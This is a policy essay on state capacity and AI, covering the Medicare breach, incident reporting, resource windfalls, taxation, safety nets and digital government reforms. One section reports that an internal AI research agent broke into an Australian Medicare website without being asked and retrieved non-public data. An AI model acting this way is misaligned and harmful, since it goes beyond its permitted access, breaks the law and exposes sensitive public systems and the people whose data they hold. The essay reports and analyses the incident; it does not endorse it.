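Few other governments could have taken a leading AI model off the market within days. The American government could because the company was in its territory and an old law gave officials broad powers. This is a fairly clear example of state capacity, but it is hard to tell whether officials used it well. According to The Information, a technology news site, in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without knowing what officials tested for or what they found, outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, and a company can't know in advance what would make its next model acceptable.

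Winter and Bullock warned that a government without settled powers might act harshly or arbitrarily when alarmed. The events of June fit that warning, but they could also be explained by the government having found a serious danger that it couldn't safely describe.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using to research medical spending hacked a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony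 Albanese gave a similar assessment in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

It took three months for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | About 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials knew | 9 days |

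OpenAI was therefore responsible for about 90% of the delay. It discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

Services Australia was slow too. The email arrived early on a Thursday, but nobody noticed it until a routine check on Friday afternoon. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. Australia's national auditor, ANAO, had warned of this kind of weakness two years earlier, in 2024. It found that Services Australia was only partly effective at managing cyber incidents and had set no time limits for assessing them or passing them on. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it, but it still handled the email slowly.

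The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, later found that official procedures were well designed for malicious attacks, but not for an incident in which an AI system had broken in without anyone telling it to. Officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. The review also found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method.

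The government moved faster once the public knew. Within a week it had ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). By November it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Ministers are also considering an offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their AI from doing harm. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing. Legislation is due in 2027.

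Australia is one of the world's better-governed countries, and it learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to report it. This shows fairly clearly that even a competent agency can't respond to something that only a foreign company knows about. A weaker state might have ignored OpenAI's email or had no security team to confirm its contents, but no other country had the same breach, so there is nothing to compare Australia's response with.

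### Why better monitoring can make a country look worse

Australia's planned reporting rules would probably increase the number of AI failures on record, even if the systems became safer. A rough equation explains why:

recorded failures = actual failures × share that someone notices × share that becomes public

Suppose one country has 100 failures, notices 80 and publishes 60. Another has 200, notices 80 and publishes 20. Anyone comparing published failures would think the first country looks three times as dangerous, although it had half as many failures.

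Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete data on Covid-19 infections and deaths. Comparing official counts would therefore have tended to underrate those countries. Excess mortality avoids much of this problem, but not when researchers subtract the official count from it, as Jang and colleagues did to estimate deaths from other causes, such as disrupted health care. After this subtraction, the typical emerging economy still had about 10% more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while advanced economies had almost no excess. Some of the extra deaths could have been from undiagnosed Covid-19.

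Only one study so far, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), has linked parts of state capacity to recorded AI failures. It followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, comparing each country with itself over time. It measured failures using the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from press reports and other public sources. It measured capacity using the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how far governments have moved their services online on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database contained any failure from that country in the following year. Once a country had at least one recorded failure, its score made no clear difference to how many it had.

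Niu's explanation is that digital administration can hide mistakes as well as prevent them. Niu compares this to imperial China, where emperors had the final say but depended on others for information. In the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who had started out as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. AI that selects documents and drafts decisions could gain similar influence over a minister, and errors might never reach anyone who would make them public.

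Australia and the Netherlands both had highly digital governments, but in each country harm to benefit claimants built up for years before it became a national scandal. In Australia, an automated system known as Robodebt sent welfare recipients demands for money that many of them did not owe, and left them to prove the demands wrong. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

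The statistical evidence is much weaker than the two cases. The main result rests on only 80 observations and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gave a significant result but could use only six of the countries. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less new information than 80 separate yearly scores would. Putting services online is also a different skill from regulating AI companies.

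Niu accepts that the data can't show whether a government is safer or just reports less of what goes wrong. The data also can't show whether better monitoring raises the count, because the index doesn't measure monitoring. One of Niu's proposals would help with both questions. When AI prepares a welfare case, the agency would log the information the system left out, so that an auditor could check whether the system regularly ignored evidence in the claimant's favour.

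Until such records exist, comparing countries by their number of recorded AI incidents will favor those that monitor least closely. It could also discourage honest reporting, since a minister who opens a hotline for AI failures will have more reported failures to explain to voters.

### What a government needs when a risk moves fast

The Medicare breach shows roughly how much each part of state capacity could have helped. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of documenting the breach, the prime minister's office could have known about 26 days sooner. If Services Australia had passed the email on the same day, that would have saved about nine days. Neither change would have affected the first 54 days, which depended on how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. To shorten that stage, a government would need the power to set monitoring standards and the staff to check whether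 companies meet them.

Legal authority would therefore have saved the most time in this case, but it is of little use without expertise. Officials need to be able to recognise when a report of a faulty website also shows that an AI system broke into it, and to test a company's assurance that its agent took no patient data. Australia had to combine what OpenAI told it with its own investigation. An agency without skilled investigators would have had to rely on the company's account alone.

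Speed alone is harder to value. The American government acted quickly, but nobody outside it can tell whether it was right. Europe is slower and has published its rules for anyone to criticise. It might be best to agree on emergency powers in advance, including who can use them and for how long, and to require officials to publish their reasons after using them.

Trust mattered during the pandemic because millions of people had to change how they lived. Withdrawing a dangerous AI model requires the cooperation of one company and perhaps a few data centres, so public trust may matter much less at that stage. Trust would become important if the harm had already spread. After an AI-assisted attack on a water supply, for example, people would have to believe an official warning to boil their water, possibly while fake warnings circulated online. Governments can gain some trust during a crisis.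 In Liberia's Ebola epidemic, the response relied on local youth leaders, pastors and imams, who learned to visit households daily and look for signs of infection.

A government's authority over an AI company also depends on where the company is based. The United States could order Anthropic to withdraw its models, but Australia could only complain to OpenAI and start writing a law. Most governments are in Australia's position, and many have a much smaller market to offer or withhold.

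## Whether capable states share windfalls more widely

An oil field can earn billions of dollars a year with a few thousand workers, and AI companies may come to resemble it. Once a company has trained a model, it can serve millions more customers by adding computers and few extra staff, so most of the income goes to the owners of the company and its data centres. Governments have handled dozens of oil and mineral booms, some well and some very badly, and these are probably the best evidence on whether capable states would share the income from AI.

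Oil windfalls are an imperfect guide to AI windfalls. In most countries the state owns the oil underground, whereas AI profits belong to private companies and a government gets only what it can tax. Companies can also move their patents and profits to countries with lower taxes, which is impossible with an oil field. Oil money comes on top of most people's wages, while AI might destroy wages as it creates profits. And if AI companies compete hard on price, much of the gain will go to their customers, and there may be no windfall to tax.

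### Natural resources, institutions and growth

In the late twentieth century, countries rich in natural resources grew more slowly on average than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A common explanation was "Dutch disease", in which resource exports push up wages and the exchange rate until other exporters can't compete. *Institutions and the resource curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2002) argues that whether resource wealth slows growth depends on a country's institutions.

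In one model of resource windfalls, each entrepreneur either runs a business or tries to grab a share of the resource money, for example through bribery or political favours. Where the rule of law is weak, grabbing pays better, and a bigger oil find draws more people into it. Each entrepreneur who gives up a business leaves the remaining businesses with fewer customers. The lost business income can exceed the oil revenue, so that national income falls. Where institutions favour producers, nobody switches to grabbing, and the oil adds to national income.

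To test this, they used data on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. The estimates they published in 2006 were

growth = −14.34R + 15.40(R × Q) + other terms

where growth is in percentage points a year and R is exports of raw materials in 1970 as a share of national income. Q is the quality of institutions from 0 to 1, an average of ratings for the rule of law, bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government will seize property or break contracts. The other terms include income in 1965, openness to trade, investment and Q on its own.

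Multiplying resources (R) by institutional quality (Q) is the important step because it allows the estimated harm from resources to vary with the quality of a country's institutions. Torvik explains that with a simpler comparison, researchers could attribute slow growth to resources when a bad bureaucracy had caused it. But when the three economists added institutions as a separate control, the estimated harm from resources hardly changed.

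A small increase in R changes growth by −14.34 + 15.40Q for each unit of R. Setting this to zero gives

Q = 14.34 / 15.40 ≈ 0.93

Above this level, resources no longer slow growth. Fifteen of the 87 countries were above it, all of them rich.

| Country | Institutional quality | Predicted effect on yearly growth if resource exports were 10% of national income higher | Actual yearly growth, 1965–1990 |
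|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 points | 3.1% |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 points | 5.7% |
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 points | 1.9% |

By this estimate, the best institutions keep resources from harming growth but do little to make them raise it. Even with a perfect institutional score, the same increase in resources would add only 0.1 points to growth.

The figure of 0.93 is very uncertain. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to seize than farmland, their coefficients implied a threshold of about 0.60, which Botswana would pass. When they left out African countries, the multiplied term shrank and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The ratings of institutions date from the 1980s, so fast growth may have improved them. R is from 1970, just before Norway began pumping oil and Botswana opened its first big diamond mine, so it misses the resource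 wealth behind the two most famous successes.

Later research has questioned whether the resource curse exists. Raw materials make up a high share of exports in countries with little industry, and whatever held industry back may also slow growth. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* avoids this problem by tracking countries before and after major resource discoveries since 1950. Discoveries led to a lasting rise in GDP per head. The gain was concentrated in countries outside the OECD, which fits poorly with the view that only the best-governed countries benefit.

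Windfalls may also damage institutions. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik describe a "double resource curse", in which resource wealth slows growth in badly governed countries and then makes their governance worse. Drago and Laine fear something like this from AI, although they expect it to affect well-governed countries too.

These studies support the persistence view on growth, though not very firmly. They provide little evidence about how widely gains are shared, because a country's GDP per head can double while most of its people gain nothing.

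### Norway, Botswana and Nigeria before the money came

When oil companies made the first big find off Norway in 1969, the country already had an honest civil service and a national insurance scheme. It had been under parliamentary government since 1884, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Parliament later set the tax on oil profits at 78% and created a fund to save the proceeds. The government now aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year. Norway could share the money through the welfare state it had built before the oil was found.

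At independence in 1966, Botswana had almost no administrative capacity, with about 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 citizens with university degrees. But its rulers faced some restraints, since chiefs traditionally had to defend their decisions in public assemblies. In 1967, the year prospectors found the first big diamond deposit, the government moved mineral rights from the tribes to the state. President Seretse Khama's own tribe gave up its rights to the deposit, which was on its land. The government also kept experienced foreign officials until it had trained its own, and negotiated a half share in the mines.

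Mehlum and colleagues reported that diamonds made up 40% of Botswana's GDP and that its growth since 1965 was the highest in the world. Diamond revenue paid for schools, clinics and roads. Yet Botswana is still one of the world's most unequal countries, partly because diamond mining employs few people and a small group owns much of the cattle. Botswana is therefore a better example of a state avoiding waste of a windfall than of one sharing it evenly.

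Nigeria began exporting oil in 1958, two years before independence, while three large regions were competing for control of the central government. It had two military coups in 1966 and then a civil war fought partly over control of the oil. When oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, the military was in power and few people could check how it spent the money. The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian estimated that the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36% in 1970 to nearly 70% in 2000.

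Nigeria also had much less oil per person than Norway. Its government received roughly $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, or little more than $100 a year for each Nigerian. That was too little to make Nigerians as rich as Norwegians, even under a perfect government.

Botswana built most of its state capacity with its windfall, which suggests that a state doesn't have to be capable before the money arrives. Restraints on the rulers seem to have mattered more. However, the Gulf monarchies have chosen to share oil income widely among citizens who can't vote them out. They have been far less generous to the foreign workers who make up most of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and people without political rights can't insist on a share.

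### Who bears the losses after a shock

AI could also bring sudden losses, for example to a country that relies on call centres for export income. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when oil prices jumped and many developing countries that had been growing well stopped growing. Rodrik (1998), in *Where Did All The Growth Go?*, asked why some recovered and others didn't. His argument amounts to

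fall in growth = size of the shock × (social conflict / institutions for managing conflict)

When a country has to pay more for its imports, someone has to become poorer. If each group fights to make the others pay, the government may put off raising taxes or devaluing the currency, which makes the eventual loss greater. One formula for this effect makes the fall in growth proportional to social conflict divided by the quality of institutions. If the same shock hits two countries, and one has twice the social conflict and half the quality of institutions, the formula implies that its growth falls four times as much.

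Rodrik measured conflict by inequality and ethnic division, and institutions by the quality of government, the rule of law, democratic rights and social safety nets. Growth fell most after 1975 in divided countries where these institutions were weak. This suggests that sharing losses fairly can benefit growth as well as the people who receive help. But the institutional measures cover both capacity and accountability, so the result can't show which a country needs more.

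Raters may also have marked governments down because their economies had collapsed. *Political Institutions and Growth Collapses* (Panizza, Gaviria and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by using constitutional and political limits on what a country's leaders can do alone, instead of ratings. Countries with tighter limits recovered faster. That favours accountability as the explanation, since such limits usually make it harder for a government to act.

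### Taxes when wages shrink

About half the tax revenue of a typical OECD country comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages. Suppose an economy produces 100, taxes wages at 30% and taxes income from capital at 15%:

| | Wages are 60% of income | Wages are 20% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Revenue from capital | 6 | 12 |
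| Total | 24 | 18 |

The government loses a quarter of its revenue just when more people need help. To recover that revenue, it would have to raise the tax on capital to 22.5%. If AI also doubled the size of the economy, revenue would rise to 36 with no change in tax rates. The government could then spend more than before, though it would still have a smaller share of the economy to redistribute.

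Raising the tax on wages would eventually stop working. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that such a tax could raise as a share of output:

maximum = w / (1 + εw)

Here w is the share of income paid as wages, and ε is how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when wages are 60% of income, and 18% when they are 20%. Reaching 18% would take a tax rate of 91%.

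Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption. People have to spend money to benefit from it, so a tax on spending reaches both wages and inherited wealth. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. It also discourages investment less than a tax on ordinary returns to capital. But replacing all US taxes, which raise about 25% of GDP, would require a consumption tax rate of about 37.5%. No European country has a standard rate of value-added tax (VAT) above 27%, and higher rates make evasion more tempting.

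They also favour taxing rents, which are profits beyond what it takes to get someone to invest. Land, radio spectrum and monopoly power all produce rents. A government could in principle take nearly all of a rent without reducing investment. But tax officials would have to decide how much of an AI company's profit was rent and how much was a fair reward for risking billions on a model that might have failed.

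The same reasoning distinguishes taxes on AI consumption from taxes on AI investment. A tax on AI subscriptions sold to households is a consumption tax, which existing VAT systems could collect. A tax on chips or robots makes it more expensive for firms to invest, so Korinek and Lockwood would mainly save it for a later stage, when AI systems might reinvest most of what they earn and people consume little of it. The government could then take a share of the AI systems' capital each year. In their simplest model the best share is about 4%, because people discount the future at roughly that rate. In a variant with fast growth it is about 11%.

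All this would make a good tax office more valuable. Officials would need to tell household purchases from business ones, value unusual assets and question the accounts of very large companies. Still, the countries with the best tax offices depend most on taxing wages, so they stand to lose the most revenue at first. African governments, by contrast, already get around half of their tax revenue from taxes on goods and services.

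The model also assumes that the government wants everyone to benefit, which even a very good tax office can't ensure. Like Drago and Laine, Carvalho doubts that governments would keep wanting this once elites no longer needed workers. He argues that rich countries built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolution.

### Safety nets for people who lose work

Chinese imports put many factory workers out of work in the 1990s and 2000s, and their experience is a useful guide to how governments treat people who lose out from economic change. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared American areas whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, household wages fell by about $550 a year per working-age adult, and government payments rose by about $58 per person. Hardly any of the increase came from the programme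 for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

Denmark lets firms dismiss workers easily but offers those who lose their jobs generous benefits and retraining. The economist Hâle Utar followed Danish textile workers after Europe lifted quotas on Chinese clothing in 2002. They still earned less for years, and workers whose skills were useful only in manufacturing found it hardest to move into services. The safety net made these losses easier to live with but didn't restore the workers' careers.

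The American government was able to send people money, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. American workers got less help than Danish workers mostly because of political choices. High capacity therefore makes generous support possible without making it likely.

Many poorer countries could not provide such support quickly even if they wanted to. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection, and that another 400 million would get too little to keep them out of poverty if they lost their jobs. Most schemes cover only formal employees. Someone who sells phone credit on the street has no employer to pay contributions, and often no record of earnings that an official could check.

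Rwanda's EjoHeza savings scheme, which began in 2017, lets people pay in by phone whenever they have money and keep the same account when they change jobs. It took five years to reach 3 million savers. Togo quickly launched a digital programme to pay informal workers during the pandemic in April 2020, because mobile money was already widespread there. Neither government faces strong checks on its power, so a state can build useful payment systems without much accountability.

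However, EjoHeza mostly helps people save their own money. A government can share AI income through a payment system only if it has such income to distribute. For governments that do, the World Bank suggests setting triggers in advance, so that a sharp rise in unemployment claims in one occupation would start payments automatically. Some governments in the Sahel already use such triggers for droughts. The triggers work only if somebody collects job data promptly, and they could miss the many informal workers who never file a claim.

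### Giving people a stake in advance

A government could own part of the AI companies, or help its citizens own shares, instead of waiting to tax the profits. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but people keep their jobs. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should be worth far more.

The United States has taken some steps in this direction, though not mainly because of AI. A 2025 law gives $1,000 to every American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account invested in shares of American companies. This resembles what economists call universal basic capital, but the sum is small. Even if an account grew twentyfold by the time the child turned 18, it would hold $20,000, or roughly four months of typical full-time pay.

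In August 2025 the US government also acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A capable state can evidently get a share of technology income quickly when it has something a company needs. But these deals don't require the government to pass the money on to the public.

AI developers could also adopt a windfall clause, committing in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the company, and an earlier cap on investors' returns was removed. The foundation could become enormously rich, but a board that the public does not elect will decide who benefits.

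### Profits earned in another country

A well-run state can't share profits it has no right to tax. Suppose a Portuguese insurer replaces staff who cost €10 million a year with an American AI service that costs €6 million. If Portugal taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, it loses €3 million in wage tax and gains €0.6 million in tax on the insurer's extra profit. The €6 million leaves the country. Some of the staff will find other jobs, but if AI can do those jobs too, Portugal will have less and less to tax.

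Under Development, a newsletter about poorer countries, expects the gains from using AI to be much smaller than the gains from owning the best models. It predicts that most of the world will become "net importers of intelligence". It also points out that if AI no longer needs human supervisors, poor countries can't count on earning money by supplying them. The forecast depends on the best models staying profitable. If free or cheap models are nearly as good, the people who use them will keep more of the benefit.

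More than 100 countries already charge VAT when their residents buy digital services from abroad. The tax raises money to share at home, but the country's own consumers pay most of it, so only part of it comes out of the foreign company's profits.

Taxing the company more directly has proved difficult. Canada planned a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, but dropped it in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Britain has kept a similar 2% tax. In 2021, about 140 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In June 2025 the G7 group of rich countries accepted that American companies should be exempt from parts of it, and a wider group agreed in January 2026. Countries can still apply the minimum to profits that American companies report locally, but not easily to profits reported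 elsewhere.

Canada has one of the world's more competent tax agencies, but that made little difference because Canada lacked bargaining power over the country where the companies are based. In terms of the earlier equation, its result depended more on λ, the influence of the leading country, than on its own governance.

Norway has another way to reach foreign profits: its oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including large stakes in American technology firms. If the fund owned the same share of AI companies with combined annual profits of a trillion dollars, Norway's part would be worth about $2,700 per Norwegian. This is one of the clearest cases of past good governance helping a country benefit from AI, but it depended on decades of saving and large oil revenues. A well-run country with no windfall to invest could copy Norway's rules but would earn far less.

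Countries without such savings would depend on others to share with them. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries build basic AI skills, data and computing power. That is less than 0.5 per cent of what American technology companies are spending on computing clusters that year. The fund would not give poorer countries a claim on the profits from AI.

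## Whether a state can acquire capacity quickly, through AI or through reform

Rwanda and Togo built digital payment systems within a few years, so a poor state can gain some abilities fast. If AI made this possible throughout government, present differences between countries would matter much less, as the reset model predicts. Whether AI can do this depends on what weak states lack.

AI can give a tax office skills such as reading returns, estimating which firms are hiding income and drafting payment demands, but it can't by itself provide legal authority, political will, compliance or legitimacy.

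Suppose officials in a weak state detect 40% of unpaid tax, pursue half of what they detect and collect half of what they pursue, so they recover 10% of the total. If AI raised detection to 80%, they would recover 20%. In a more capable state, officials might detect 60%, pursue 90% of that and collect 90% of what they pursue. Raising detection to 80% there would increase recovery from 49% to 65%. The capable state would gain 16 percentage points and the weak one 10, even though detection rose by 20 points in the capable state and 40 in the weak one.

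Weak states often have bigger problems than a lack of skill. In the experiment with undeliverable letters that Hanson and Sigman used to check their capacity estimates, all the countries had agreed to return such letters within 30 days. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016) point out in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* that every letter came back from Finland, Norway and Uruguay within 90 days, while none came back from 25 other countries, including Egypt, Fiji, Ghana and Honduras. Returning a letter takes little expertise, so the post offices in those 25 countries probably lacked staff with a reason to do it, or managers who would notice if they didn't.

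*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a similar problem in Indian schools. In 1996, researchers visited rural government schools in several states and found 48% of teachers absent. The government later spent heavily on buildings, hiring and training. When the researchers returned in 2008, more children had enrolled, but preliminary results again showed 48% of teachers absent. Officials already knew about the absences, so using AI to record them would add no new information, though an AI tutor might help the children in those classrooms.

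Governments give a different explanation. In a World Bank survey, those in low- and middle-income countries most often named shortages of data, funding and talent as barriers to using AI. These shortages are real, but the survey may miss a lack of political interest, since officials are unlikely to report that their minister isn't interested.

### Quick gains from digital systems

Forecasting is probably the easiest gain, because a forecast can be useful without anyone having to obey it. Conventional weather models need expensive computers, but some AI models can run on a laptop once trained. Google's Flood Hub gives 80 countries free flood forecasts. According to the World Bank, giving farmers monsoon forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana produced benefits more than half as large as those from big irrigation schemes.

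AI has also helped Kenya's courts, which send some disputes to mediators to reduce a large backlog. Court officers used to find mediators by phone and keep records in spreadsheets, and a case could wait ten days for a mediator. An algorithm now suggests one immediately, a court officer makes the final choice, and most cases have a mediator within a day. The World Bank reports a forecast that the algorithm will eventually raise the rate at which cases are resolved by up to 8%. The judiciary already had digital records and the authority to appoint mediators, so it needed AI only to improve how they were matched to cases.

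Poorer states may also have fewer old computer systems to replace. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists such systems among the barriers to using AI in government, along with problems with skills, data and money. But a ministry that keeps its files on paper has little to give an AI system until somebody digitises them.

India shows that a poor country can build digital infrastructure at a scale and speed few rich countries have matched. In 2010 it began issuing Aadhaar numbers, which link each person's identity to their fingerprints and iris scans, and by June 2015 it had issued more than 850 million. A payment system launched in 2016 now handles billions of transfers a month.

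The rest of the Indian state did not improve as quickly. Andrews and colleagues estimate that its overall capability slipped slightly between 1996 and 2012. They note that India put a spacecraft in orbit around Mars in 2014 while still struggling to provide basic health care and schooling. A new agency with a few hundred engineers and strong political support can enrol a billion people without being able to get a million teachers to come to work.

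The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for AI in government. In April 2026 it said half of its government sectors and services would, within two years, use agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions without waiting for a person. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the prime minister was checking on the work by 12 May.

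The Emirates, though, already have a strong state. They are one of only eight developing countries, out of 102, that Andrews and colleagues rate as having strong capability, and the plan builds on 20 years of digitisation. The government also has ample authority and political will. One danger is that ministers whose careers depend on speed will count the systems they have installed instead of checking whether the decisions are right.

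### Fingerprints and wages in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence that technology can improve a corrupt administration comes from Andhra Pradesh, an Indian state that had 85 million people at the time. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied smartcards that used fingerprints to identify people collecting government money. The state used the cards for pensions and for a national scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year.

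Under the old system, a local official recorded how much each person had worked and often kept the passbooks that workers needed to withdraw their pay. If someone had earned 100 rupees, the official could report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60. Under the new system, the money went through a bank to a woman living in the village, who paid it out after a machine matched the worker's fingerprint to the worker's card.

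The state government let the researchers choose by lottery which subdistricts would start first. They compared 112 that started early with 45 that started more than two years later, in an area with about 19 million people. They counted every village in the early subdistricts, even where the rollout had stalled, so the results include the effects of delays and obstruction. They measured leakage as

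leakage = (amount the government paid out − amount households received) / amount the government paid out

| Outcome | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|
| Leakage from the work scheme | Down 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% |
| Leakage from pensions | Down 2.8 points, from about 6% |
| Wait for wages after finishing work | 5.8 to 10 days shorter |
| Time spent collecting each wage payment | 22 minutes shorter |
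| Households that got work from the scheme | Up 7.1 points, from 42% |

Households earned 24% more from the work scheme, although the government spent no more on it. The reduction in leakage from the scheme was worth about $38.5 million a year, over nine times the cost of the new payment system.

Payments were faster in villages that had switched, whether or not the worker had a card, so the improvement probably came from changing who handled the money. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests the fingerprint check stopped the fraud. The lottery did not decide who got a card within a village, so these comparisons between people with and without cards are less reliable than the main results.

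The trial weakens the case for a strict division between skills, which technology can supply, and honesty, which it can't. The cards made it harder to collect someone else's pay, so payments depended less on local officials' honesty. But the project needed the support of senior officials. Local officials who were losing money tried to influence who would hand out the cash, and passed on complaints about the cards far more often than praise. The state government nearly scrapped the project in 2013, even though about 90% of the people using the cards preferred them. It kept the cards partly because of the trial's results. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast this with an Indian scheme to monitor nurses' attendance. After the government took over that scheme from the charity running the pilot, people with an interest in the old arrangements undermined it.

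The reform also took longer than the two-year trial. It began in 2006, but in eight districts the banks made so little progress that the state started again with different banks in 2010. The researchers ran the trial in those eight districts, after other districts had solved the main problems. By 2012, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts used the new system. Andhra Pradesh also had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states, which may struggle to copy the reform, according to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*. A state therefore needs some capacity already to gain more in this way.

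### What governments have gained from AI so far

OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that governments in 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed used AI, though mostly for routine work. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the latest answers describe 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common.

| Government activity | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
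|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 70% | 86% |
| Public services | 67% | 75% |
| Policymaking | 33% | 36% |
| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 33% |

Some of the reported gains are large. South Korean officials use AI to draft invitations to bid for contracts, which has cut preparation time by 70%. In Brazil, a system called Alice checks public purchases for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it examined nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth about €4.15 billion. It also helped cut audit time from 400 days to 8.

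Governments rarely check whether their AI is worth the money. Only 10 of the 36 countries had measured the effects of even one use of AI in government. Half said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings, but the OECD questions what that evidence is. Without measurements, a ministry can't show that a successful trial deserves more money or that an unsuccessful one should end, which is one reason so many projects remain pilots.

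Evidence from poorer countries is even scarcer. The World Bank describes a search of more than 280,000 papers that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 of these studies tested frontline care tools with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and 17 of those measured effects on health, quality of care or cost.

A success in one country may not transfer to another. Togo's pandemic payment programme used satellite images and mobile phone records to estimate which people were poorest. The researchers involved estimated that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area would have. Similar methods had mixed results in Afghanistan and, in the World Bank's view, arguably failed in Bangladesh. People without phones, who are often among the poorest, don't appear in the phone records.

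Governments in poorer countries mostly buy AI for forecasting, analysing satellite images and supporting decisions, all uses that small teams of specialists can run. Tools for teachers and nurses are harder to introduce because thousands of people need devices, connections and training. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income countries in the World Bank's survey also called AI's weakness in local languages an important barrier.

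The World Bank warns that AI added to a badly designed process will automate the process's inefficiencies. It also advises governments to treat AI as a running cost. If a ministry buys a system and then disbands the team that understands it, the system will get worse as rules and data change, and the ministry may have to pay the supplier again to fix it.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

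The Australian and Dutch governments are among the world's more capable and had the staff, data and legal systems that weak states lack, but both used automation in ways that harmed tens of thousands of people or more.

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used tax records to find people who might have under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only totals for longer periods, so the system spread those totals evenly across fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then correctly claimed benefits in the second half while earning nothing. The system would treat the student as having earned A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, and calculate that the agency had overpaid them.

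Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff checked discrepancies in welfare recipients' reported income with employers. Robodebt instead relied on recipients to find payslips that could be several years old, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

Officials had good reason to know that the method was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would need new legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against it in individual cases. The department didn't appeal, which kept the issue out of the higher courts, where a ruling would have been public and binding. The government conceded only in 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

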